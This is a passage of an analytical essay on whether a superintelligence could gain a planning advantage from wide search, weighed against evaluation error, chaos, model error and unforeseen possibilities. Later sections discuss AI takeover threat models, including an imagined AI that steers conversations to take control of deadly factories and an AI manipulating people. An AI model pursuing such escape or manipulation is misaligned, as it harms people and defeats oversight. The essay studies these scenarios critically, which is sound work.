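| Class A | 57 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Class B | 34 | 4.8 | 2.9 |

The masters chose clearly better moves than the players in classes A and B, but examined no more positions than the class A players. They considered half as many first moves and followed each one further. Klein's fireground commanders also did well while considering very few options.

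Strong players search more when they need to. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) reviews later studies in which stronger players searched more, especially in complicated positions. In one, Campitelli and Gobet found that strong masters sometimes searched ten times as much as players in earlier experiments, though this was still only several hundred positions per move.

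When IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it examined 200 million positions a second and he examined about two, according to Jonathan Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001). Deep Blue won the match by 3.5 points to 2.5. So a wide search can make up for weaker judgment, but Deep Blue had to examine 100 million times as many positions as Kasparov to win narrowly.

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, later beat a much wider search with a narrower one. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, report that it examined about 60,000 positions a second, against 60 million for Stockfish, then a champion among conventional chess programs. AlphaZero won 155 of their 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Stockfish judged positions by rules that people had written and tuned. AlphaZero instead used a neural network, both to judge positions and to decide which moves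 deserved a closer look. (Stockfish's developers added a neural network of their own in 2020.)

Counting positions exaggerates the contrast somewhat. AlphaZero needed far more arithmetic for each position and ran on specialised chips. It had also done much of its exploring before the match, by playing millions of games against itself and storing the results in its network.

Search during the game still mattered. The website chess24 reports that AlphaZero kept winning with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time but lost with a thirtieth. An earlier version of the work, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. If this holds elsewhere, good judgment both substitutes for exploration and makes further exploration more useful.

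### How strength grows with computing

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how training compute affects playing strength in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-type models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similarly steady gains in Connect Four and Pentago.

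At Hex, a player with twice as much compute as its opponent won roughly two games in three. Jones points out that a very simple contest gives the same result. Each player draws random numbers, with the count proportional to its compute, and the highest number wins. If one draws 2,000 and the other 1,000, each of the 3,000 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times in three. He suggests that each Hex player may in effect have a pool of strategies, and that whoever has the better strategy wins, though he grants that the similar results could be a coincidence.

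In this contest, the chance of winning depends only on the ratio between how many numbers each player draws. A player who draws a million numbers barely improves on its own best by drawing another million, but a rival who stays at 1,000 still loses 99.9% of the time. Diminishing returns therefore don't protect the weaker side in a competition, though a ceiling on performance can. On the small boards in the experiment, the best models reached perfect play, and more computing didn't help after that.

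Jones also found that, on the 9×9 board, ten times as much training made up for about 15 times less search during play. But each trained model's strength levelled off as it searched more, so a planner with fixed judgment can't improve indefinitely just by looking at more moves.

### The best of N options

Outside games, a simple calculation shows how much considering more options helps. Suppose a planner picks the best of N options drawn at random from all possible options. The table gives the expected value of that pick, in standard deviations above the average option.

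| Options examined | Normally distributed values | Heavy-tailed values |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 13.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 155 |

With a normal distribution, the best option improves very slowly as N grows, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of N. Going from a thousand options to a million adds 1.62, only slightly more than the 1.54 added by going from one to ten. In the heavy-tailed column, the chance of an option being worth more than x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. The expected value of the best option then grows with the cube root of N, so examining a thousand times as many options makes it about ten times as large.

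A delivery company choosing a route has even less to gain from a wider search than the normal column suggests, because no route can beat the shortest one. Business ventures and research ideas are probably closer to the heavy-tailed column, since a few succeed enormously while most achieve little. The case that a superintelligence could gain an advantage by considering neglected options is much stronger for choices like these.

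The calculation assumes that options are drawn at random, but good planners don't find them that way. Suppose an expert thinks of only three options, all from the best ten-thousandth of what is possible. A random search would have to examine about 30,000 options to find three that good. This may be why a chess master can play well while considering only three first moves. A machine that examines a million random plans would still do better than the expert on average, but by much less than if the expert's three options were also random.

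### Errors of evaluation

So far the planner has known the true value of every option. In practice planners rely on estimates, and the option with the highest estimate tends to be one they have overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's article *Optimizer’s curse*, has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates are right on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the planner expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. The disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to the paper's figures.

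Suppose a planner chooses among a million options whose true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its estimates have normal errors with the same standard deviation. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest is about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, or 6.88. On average, half of this comes from true value and half from error, so the chosen option is worth about 3.44 more than the average option. A planner with perfect judgment could do as well with about 2,000 options.

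Better judgment helps a great deal here. If the planner could halve its errors in judging options, the best-looking of 10,000 options would be as good as the best-looking of a million was before. An AI with a fixed amount of computation would often do better by studying fewer options more carefully.

Smith and Winkler recommend reducing each estimate according to how unreliable it is, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Suppose a familiar plan has an estimate of 2 with a typical error of 0.5, and a strange plan has an estimate of 3 with a typical error of 2. Dividing each estimate by one plus the square of its error gives 1.6 for the familiar plan and 0.6 for the strange one, so the planner should choose the familiar plan. This prevents disappointment and can improve the choice, but it can't add information the estimates lack. If all the estimates are equally unreliable, the adjustment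 doesn't change their order.

Errors do much more harm if they are heavy-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when someone accepts only options that score above a threshold, and keeps raising that threshold. They treated each score as the sum of a true value and an independent error. If large errors are rare enough and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options rises without limit. But if the errors have a heavy tail and the true values have a much lighter one, the average true value of the accepted options falls back towards the average for all options, because almost every extreme score comes from a huge error.

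The next table applies this to choosing among a million options. The heavy-tailed errors exceed x with probability 1/x³, and their standard deviation (0.87) is slightly smaller than that of the normal errors. The figures are again standard deviations above the average option.

| How the planner chooses | True value with normal errors | True value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best-looking of 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
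| Best-looking of 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.04 |
| Perfect test of 100 options taken at random | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Perfect test of the 100 best-looking of 1,000,000 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

With heavy-tailed errors, going from a thousand options to a million makes the choice worse, and barely better than picking at random. The last row shows how much a reliable test helps when the planner can use it only 100 times. With normal errors, testing a shortlist recovers most of the value lost to the errors. With heavy-tailed errors, testing a shortlist from a million options is hardly better than testing 100 options picked at random, because most of the options on the shortlist are there only because of huge errors.

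It is uncertain how heavy the tails are in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs that score the answers of language models, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also say that the assumption that errors are independent is probably false in practice.

More options can do harm even when all the scores are normal, if bad options are harder to judge than good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this for right and wrong answers. Suppose right answers score higher by an average of d, but the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores is larger by g. The best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring right one at roughly

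N = e^(d²/2g²).

If d is 1 and g is 0.3, this is about 260. Extra answers help up to about that number, because right answers usually score higher. With many more, a wrong answer becomes increasingly likely to get the top score. Plans may well follow this pattern, since strange ones are probably worse than ordinary ones on average and are certainly harder to judge.

### Mathematics and software

When a problem has a reliable test, a planner can try many unlikely ideas, because the test will reject the bad ones. For example, a programmer can run a program to see whether it works, and proof-checking software can verify each step of a mathematical proof.

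*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested language models by having them attempt the same problem many times. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, one model fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250 attempts, using the benchmark's own tests to identify working fixes. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

The benefit almost disappeared without a test to identify correct answers. A small model found at least one correct answer to 82.9% of a set of competition mathematics problems with 100 attempts at each, and to 98.44% with 10,000. But the program then had to choose one answer to each problem, either by taking the most common or by using a reward model. It missed many of the new correct answers, so with the better method, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

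*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) reports the same gap for another small model, which made 256 attempts at each of 500 problems. At least one attempt was correct for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%, and this second figure had almost stopped rising after 64 attempts. A vote picks the answer the model gives most often, so if the model tends to give a particular wrong answer, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick it.

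Voting is even less suitable when a problem has several good answers, as most planning problems do. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are good but divided equally among four plans, while the other 40% all propose the same bad plan. Each good plan gets 15% of the votes, so the bad one wins. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and reports a test of the effect on questions about cause and effect. Choosing from the same sets of eight answers, a formal checker picked a valid one 42.1% of the time, while voting, a reward model and a language model acting as judge all stayed near 30%.

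A checker that sometimes passes wrong answers puts a limit on what more attempts can achieve, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and the checker passes every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of passed answers that are right is

p / [p + (1 − p)f].

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so making more attempts raises the chance that some answer passes without making a passed answer more likely to be right. If p and f are both 1%, about half of the passed answers are right. If only one answer in a million is right and f is still 1%, about one passed answer in 10,000 is right. So the rarer the right answers are, the more reliable the checker has to be. On two sets of programming problems with incomplete tests, Stroebl and colleagues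 found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once they included a penalty for accepting a wrong program.

An imperfect checker is still useful for a modest search. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that the success rate after N attempts is at most N × f lower than it would be with a checker that had no false passes, where f is the false-pass rate. If f is 0.1%, 20 attempts lose at most two percentage points. For the same guarantee in a search through a million candidates, f would need to be well below one in a million.

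Proof checkers come close to this. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge made the proof with the AI model Claude, and that it consists of about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, with no human-readable version. A day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code proves the hypothesis. Alpöge had guided Claude repeatedly for months, so this was not a blind search through millions of attempts. But the checker let mathematicians confirm that the proof was correct before anyone understood it, and political strategists have no comparable way to check a plan.

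Even a proof checker tests only what someone has written down formally. A program that compares only the final answer with a key can accept a solution whose reasoning is wrong, and *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that more attempts did not reduce this problem.

### Plans that nobody can test cheaply

Software can check some parts of a plan for winning an election or a war, such as whether an army has enough lorries to move its fuel or whether a proposed law contradicts an existing one. A search through a million plans could remove those that fail these checks, which may be a real advantage over a human staff that checks five. But success also depends on how voters, allies and enemies react, and a planner usually finds that out only by carrying out the plan.

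Until then, the planner has only estimates, which are probably least accurate for plans that nobody has tried, because there are few comparable cases to learn from. A wide search adds these untried plans to the list. A planner who simulates a million plans and chooses the one that scores best will tend to get one that exploits a mistake in the simulation, such as a simulated enemy who never attacks at night. Chess programs avoid this because they calculate with the actual rules of the game.

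Planners can sometimes test their options before choosing one. A company can show 100 advertisements to small groups of customers before paying for a national campaign, and a government can try a policy in one city. An AI that generated unusual ideas for such trials could gain a lot, as the last row of the table on errors suggests. But some plans, such as invasions, can't be tested this way. Trials also take time, can reveal the plan to rivals, and miss effects that appear only at full scale.

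*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even a small advantage could be decisive. It says that groups have repeatedly used fairly small leads in science, technology and strategic planning to dominate others, citing the Spanish conquistadors as an example. The Hex results support part of this, since players with modestly more compute won most games. The conquistadors are weaker evidence about planning, because steel weapons, horses, many local allies and European diseases also helped them.

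### Attackers and defenders

In a conflict, wide exploration may favour the attacker, because defenders have to block every route, just as a homeowner has to lock every window to keep a burglar out. On this argument, a superintelligence would only need to find one route that the defenders had overlooked, even if it predicted events poorly and misjudged most of its options.

Suppose a computer system has 1,000 weaknesses. The defender finds and fixes each with probability d, and the attacker independently finds each with probability a. The attacker finds at least one that is still open with probability

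1 − [1 − a(1 − d)]^1000.

The table assumes that the attacker finds only 10% of the weaknesses.

| Share that the defender fixes | Weaknesses left on average | Chance that the attacker finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 1% |

A defender who fixes 99% of the weaknesses can still lose most of the time to an attacker who misses 90% of them, and the attacker's advantage grows with the number of weaknesses.

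Defenders can search too. The table shows that a defender who is thorough enough is fairly safe, and AI could make that thoroughness practical. Defenders also have the advantages of examining their own system from the inside and starting before anyone attacks. If both sides use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same weaknesses, so the defender will already have fixed most of what the attacker finds. Because the table assumes independent searches, it overstates the defender's risk in that case, but it understates the risk if the attacker's AI is so much better that it finds kinds of weakness the defender's can't.

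Finding a weakness doesn't help a defender who can't fix it in time. Software companies can write a patch within days, but hospitals and power stations may take months to install it. Some defences avoid this problem because they work even against attacks that nobody has identified. A proof that a program never writes outside its own memory rules out every attack that needs it to, and an offline backup helps whatever the attacker did to the original.

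Many attacks also need several steps, which partly reverses the asymmetry, because the attacker has to get every step right and the defender needs to notice only one. If an intruder has to get through five stages and has an 80% chance of passing each one unnoticed, the chance of passing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Attackers also differ in whether they can test their plans. Someone who attacks widely used software can often install a copy and try millions of methods in private until one works, so a wide search helps a lot. Coup plotters can't rehearse against the real army. They have to rely on estimates of who will obey orders, so the plan that looks best out of a million is likely to be one whose chances they have overestimated.

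## Limits that more exploration does not remove

A superintelligence that can't test a plan beforehand has to predict the result. However many scenarios it examined, it would still face four obstacles: small errors that grow, possibilities that multiply faster than computing power, mistakes in its model of the world, and events it has no concept for.

### Chaos and forecast horizons

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing about the future would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos rules out such certainty. The superintelligence it imagines has unlimited thinking ability and memory but must obey the laws of physics, so it has to start from measurements that contain some error. In a chaotic system such errors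 grow exponentially. Better instruments can reduce the initial error but not eliminate it, because atoms move randomly and quantum mechanics limits precision.

Suppose a forecast starts with an error δ, which grows to δe^(λt) after t days. It reaches the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, Δ, after

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Mathematicians call the growth rate of errors, λ, the Lyapunov exponent. John D. Cook's *Lyapunov exponents* (2022) describes it as a measure of how quickly exact prediction stops being possible and only statistical prediction remains. If errors double every two days, λ is ln(2)/2, or about 0.35 a day. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by ln(1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. Extending the forecast by a year would require reducing the initial error by a factor of about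 10⁵⁵.

Simulations run from many different starting points can show a great deal about what might happen, but however many are run, even a million, they can't show which starting point is the real one.

Under ordinary chaos, a forecaster could in principle predict as far ahead as desired by starting with a small enough error. The atmosphere seems not to allow this. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that errors in the position and strength of large storm systems double about every three days, while errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the small eddies within clouds faster still. These small errors then spread to the larger scales. Suppose a weather model divides the air into boxes and gives good forecasts for seven days. If halving the size of the boxes adds half of seven days, halving it again adds a quarter, and so on, then the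 forecasts could not extend beyond 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days, however small the boxes.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed this kind of limit in 1969. Palmer says nobody knows whether it follows strictly from the equations of fluid flow, but simulations support it. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig started a physics-based model from states that differed by a thousandth of today's measurement uncertainty. After about two weeks, even these differences affected the largest weather patterns.

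One recent experiment challenges the two-week limit. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting state of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecast matched the weather that followed. They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The adjustment reduced the ten-day error by 86%, and in a smaller set of more precise runs the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. But it relied on the weather that followed. Without hindsight, a forecaster couldn't tell which starting state was the good one, just as they couldn't identify the most accurate of the 7,424 weather runs. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to a different AI model, the improvement peaked at 21% on day four, so much of the adjustment had probably compensated for GraphCast's errors. Selz and Craig also found that neither model realistically reproduces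 the rapid growth of small errors, so both are doubtful evidence of the atmosphere's real limit.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through a simpler case. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, that stand L = 5 cm apart. Suppose two possible paths are a distance d apart when they reach a disk. Because its surface is curved, they meet it at angles that differ by at least d/R, and they leave in directions that differ by twice as much. By the next disk they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d. An error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) therefore grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can't tell whether the ball will hit the next one or miss it. A thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by only about four bounces, and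 quantum mechanics prevents anyone from locating the ball much more precisely than this.

### Predicting frequencies and steering

The statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when particular outcomes are not. Nobody can forecast the weather in London on a particular day next January, but the records give a good estimate of the chance of frost. That may be enough for someone who needs only a probability, and running many scenarios can improve the estimate, as it did for British winter rainfall. But a superintelligence's advantage over people is likely to be smaller beyond the forecast horizon, because forecasts there are usually close to a base rate that people can look up.

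Heninger and Johnson note that some chaotic systems don't have stable statistics either. The frequencies may themselves change unpredictably, or the system may settle into one of several patterns depending on how it started. Human history may be like this. In a passage that Sotala quotes, Kahneman and Klein say the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but they doubt that anyone could know how. A forecaster in 1880 could have listed "a dictator starts a world war" as a scenario, but could not have predicted which children would be born, however many scenarios they explored.

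Individual people may be partly unpredictable for similar reasons. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, which also published Heninger and Johnson's argument, reports that networks of neurons can behave chaotically, with errors growing on a timescale of less than a second. An AI might therefore be unable to manipulate someone by simulating their brain and trying out different messages, but it wouldn't necessarily need such a simulation. A fraudster who sends a million emails and fools one recipient in a thousand gets a thousand victims without predicting what any particular person will do.

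An agent can also avoid situations it can't predict. Heninger notes that professional pinball players do this by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at ramps that return it, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the board. He still concludes that chaos limits skill. Critics of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong reply that he has shown a limit on prediction, not on control. One quotes the writer Gwern, who says that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they get tired.

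Control can require far less precision than prediction. Suppose a machine must keep the pinball within 2 cm of an intended path for 12 bounces. If it can act only at the start, it must place the ball to within about the width of an atom. But an accuracy of 4 mm is enough if it can nudge the ball after every bounce, because the error then grows only fivefold between corrections. One LessWrong critic argues that fast control, good prediction and powerful interventions can therefore substitute for one another. He gives the example of a fusion reactor, where fairly simple but very fast control systems contain a chaotic plasma.

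Steering works only while the agent can keep intervening, and AI Impacts says that the corrections have to come faster than the errors grow. Someone controlling the weather, for example, would have to adjust the inputs every day. AI Impacts also describes an imagined plan in which an AI confined to a computer makes a remark that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with the AI in control of deadly factories. No intelligence could work out such a chain in advance, but an AI that could keep talking to people might still achieve the same result by adjusting what it said along the way. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, the LessWrong copy of Heninger and Johnson's post, points out that less intelligent opponents could undo the AI's changes if they noticed and corrected them more quickly than the AI could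 respond.

The fact that prediction has a limit also doesn't show that people are near it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that a simple version of the argument from chaos would prove that humans can't plan either. A superintelligence's advantage depends on how much of the world's predictable structure people have yet to discover, and it is hard to show that little is left. Sotala notes that weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork and intuition before modern meteorology.

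Even AI Impacts thinks a superintelligence would have a considerable advantage. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones, so people helped by more limited AI could compete. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma, and that the argument supports a smaller advantage than one might expect, but not one close to zero.

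### A billion branches

Lawrence objects that uncertainty eventually outweighs anything more computation can add, partly because the number of possibilities keeps growing. Simulating the world exactly is hopeless, because the calculation becomes exponentially more complex the further ahead it goes. Any forecaster therefore has to use simplified descriptions that leave out most details. But the world differs from these descriptions in ways the forecaster doesn't know, and even working out the size of the differences can be impractical. Lawrence compares the resulting limit on intelligence to the limit in machining, where nobody can cut metal with infinite precision.

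Each yes-or-no condition added to a forecast doubles the number of possible combinations. Thirty conditions have 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. A computer that examined a million combinations a second would get through them in 18 minutes, but with sixty conditions it would need about 36,500 years. A thousand times as much computing power would let the forecaster add only ten conditions in the same time.

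However, a forecaster rarely has to examine every branch and can, for example, sample them at random in proportion to their probabilities. With a sample of 10,000 branches, the typical error in the estimated probability of an outcome is at most half a percentage point, however many branches there are in total. This works if the forecaster can judge the probability at each fork, and it is less useful for very rare outcomes.

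A good abstraction can do even better by merging branches that lead to the same result. Suppose thirty members of a committee vote on a proposal that needs sixteen votes. They can vote in about a billion ways, but only 31 totals are possible. If the members decide independently, a forecaster can consider them one at a time and track only the probability of each total so far. This takes fewer than 500 probabilities and gives the exact chance that the proposal passes. If the members influence one another, the forecaster needs a different simplification, such as dividing them into a few factions that usually vote together.

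Leaving out detail can sometimes make forecasts more accurate, with less computation. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* compares versions of the AI weather model Pangu-Weather. A version that forecasts in 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while one that uses one-hour steps gave them for only 2.0 days. Part of the difference may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each of which can add an error. But the paper also found a similar result in a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, where an AI trained on complete data forecast the large-scale pattern about seven times worse than one trained on coarse data that left out the small, fast movements. The coarser models seem to learn how small movements affect large ones without reproducing the rapid growth of small errors.

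Researchers once calculated that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. AI weather models now do it with about 40 years of data. This is a problem for Lawrence's argument, because it shows that a better forecast doesn't always require a more detailed simulation. It also shows that estimates of what is impossible can be badly wrong.

But anyone who relies on abstraction largely concedes that judgment matters more than breadth. The committee forecast is easy because someone noticed that only the total matters, not because a computer examined a billion votes. Sotala also accepts that an AI can't reach intelligent conclusions by calculating every possibility and has to learn which regularities to use, much as human experts do.

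Considering many scenarios can still help a system acquire that judgment, as it did when AlphaZero played against itself. It can also test an abstraction, by sampling branches the abstraction discards and checking that they don't matter. Both uses require feedback about which branches mattered. A chess program gets this from the rules of the game, but a political forecaster has to wait for events.

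### When the calculation is wrong

A forecaster can examine every branch of a model and still be wrong because the model itself is wrong. Holdren saw in safety studies of nuclear plants that the chance of an error in the analysis can be much larger than a tiny calculated risk. *Probing the Improbable*, by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), gives a general formula for this problem. The paper concerns safety assessments for things like the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth.

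Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a calculation puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation is flawed. Suppose also that if it is flawed, the probability of the disaster is one in a thousand. The case where the calculation is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

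Running more scenarios through the same model refines only the risk calculated by that model. If a much larger simulation reduced the calculated risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total risk, which also allows for flaws in the model, would fall by only about 0.1%. Halving the chance of a flaw would halve the total. Model error limited the largest weather ensembles in the same way.

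Model error matters much less for ordinary forecasts. If a calculation gives a 30% chance of an election result, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation is flawed can change the answer by less than a tenth of a percentage point. So model error most affects estimates of very unlikely events, where exploring more scenarios is supposed to give a superintelligence its advantage.

A superintelligence could respond by making fewer mistakes and checking its work in several ways. Suppose a second calculation reaches the same one-in-a-billion figure by a different method, and any flaws in it are independent of those in the first. The chance that both are flawed is then one in a million, and the total risk falls to about two in a billion. But if there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that both contain the same mistake, the total risk is about one in ten million, 50 times higher. Calculations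 by a single AI, or by several AIs trained on the same data, may well share mistakes.

Software can reliably check logic and arithmetic, but not whether the assumptions are true of the world. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, but it produced a lot of extra fuel. Neither checking their arithmetic nor simulating a million more explosions under the same assumption would have corrected the estimate.

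An AI could use its track record to estimate how often its calculations are flawed. But someone would have to check about three million independent calculations, and find no flaws, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million are flawed. Such a record may be possible for computer chips, but it isn't for wars or new technologies.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

In the standard theory of rational choice, which Leonard Savage set out in 1954, a decision-maker starts with a complete list of the ways the world could be and gives each a probability. New evidence moves probability between the entries on the list, but it can't add an entry. Decision theorists say that someone is unaware of a possibility if it isn't on their list, which is different from considering it and judging it impossible. A medieval doctor, for example, had no concept of a virus, so he couldn't have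 judged it unlikely that one had caused an illness.

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed that when a new possibility comes to mind, the relative probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. If a detective assigns 60% to the butler and 40% to the gardener, then thinks of the cook and assigns her 20%, the butler's probability falls to 48% and the gardener's to 32%, which keeps their ratio at three to two. The rule doesn't determine the cook's probability, and Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have objected that a new idea can also change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose the detective suspected the butler mainly because he had the only key. If the detective then learns that people can pick locks, the gardener should become a stronger suspect relative to the butler.

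Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than the alternatives they have thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that they have repeatedly failed to think of another theory that the evidence supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. He infers that today's scientists are probably missing such alternatives too.

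In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, and astronomers spent decades looking for an undiscovered planet to account for this. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the difference with a new theory, in which gravity is the curvature of space and time. An astronomer could have considered a million hidden planets, each with a different mass and orbit, without coming any closer to that explanation.

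A superintelligence would presumably have fewer of these gaps. It could combine ideas from fields that no person has studied together, and AI systems have already found things that people overlooked. Sotala mentions the Go program AlphaGo, whose moves in a 2016 match struck professionals as creative and new. In principle, an AI could list every theory that a computer program can express. But the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit of length, so the AI could try all the short ones but would need judgment to choose the tiny fraction of longer ones it had time to try.

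Thinking of the right idea may also not be enough. Mathematicians had ways to describe curved space in the 1850s, but a hidden planet was a sensible explanation for Mercury's motion, since Le Verrier had predicted Neptune in the same way in 1846. A superintelligence in 1860 might have considered the theory of curved space-time and still reasonably given it a low probability until it had more evidence.

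The AI could reserve some probability for scenarios it had not considered, based on how often events had surprised it before. This would make it less overconfident, but past surprises might be a poor guide if its own actions had created an unprecedented situation.

### Black swans and their consequences

Nassim Taleb argues in *The Black Swan* (2007) that rare events nobody expected, which he calls black swans, have shaped much of history. If so, a forecaster who does well on ordinary questions may still miss the events that matter most. In a passage from *Superforecasting* that Sotala quotes, Tetlock and Gardner respond with the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001. They have no evidence that superforecasters could have foreseen the attacks. But they think superforecasters could have forecast what came next, such as whether the United States would threaten military action if the Taliban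 refused to hand over Osama bin Laden, and whether the Taliban would comply. They argue that such events are important because of their consequences, so people who can forecast the consequences can in that sense forecast black swans.

This is a good answer for someone who has time to respond. It is less useful to someone the event kills or ruins, as when a surprise attack destroys the forces that would have fought back. The questions Tetlock and Gardner give also concern the first weeks and months after an event. Its largest effects may take decades to appear, and further surprises can change them in the meantime.

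The answer also supports a different kind of advantage from the one wide exploration is supposed to give. A forecaster doesn't need to have listed a surprise in advance to predict its consequences well once it has happened. Sotala expects an AI to have this kind of advantage after a rare event.

### Adapting faster than opponents

Sotala concluded that an AI couldn't plan for every contingency but could still learn and react faster than its human opponents. This would make all four limits matter less, because an agent that frequently corrects its course can manage with less accurate long-range forecasts and an incomplete list of scenarios.

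To support the claim about learning, he notes that human brains face limits unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be, such as the size of the birth canal, the energy that brain cells use and the speed of signals between them. He says it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of intelligence began to level off exactly where those limits stopped human evolution. He also cites a long-running study of young people in the top 1% of ability. In the lowest quarter of this group, 3.8% later earned patents and 0.4% got tenure at a leading American university, compared with 7.5% and 3% in the highest quarter. This is evidence that more ability keeps helping within the human range, though the study can't show what happens beyond it.

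Sotala gives less support for the claim that learning quickly would let an AI win. Learning requires feedback, and he cites research showing that professionals such as intelligence analysts gain little skill from experience because they often never find out whether they were right. He suggests that an AI could make up for this by studying the vast record of human behaviour online. That might teach it how people usually behave, but they might behave differently in a conflict with a superintelligence, which would be a new situation. If an AI has to wait a month to see how a government responds, thinking faster won't make that feedback arrive sooner.

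The comparison with games assumes that the better player can learn something useful from each move the opponent makes. Opponents can prevent this by acting at random. If a guard rolls a die every night to choose one of six routes, a burglar who thinks a million times faster still has only a one-in-six chance of guessing the route in advance. The burglar could do better by watching where the guard goes, but only if he has time to act on what he sees.

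The largest assumption is that a superintelligence would compete against people working alone. Sotala makes this comparison, but he notes that by the time anyone builds a general AI, people will also have sophisticated AI systems for narrower tasks, and could use some of them to detect the general AI and respond. He calls this an important question but leaves it outside the scope of his article. His evidence about human brains is a reason to expect that a superintelligence would learn faster than people working alone, but it does little to show whether a superintelligence would adapt faster than governments and companies with fast AI systems of their own.
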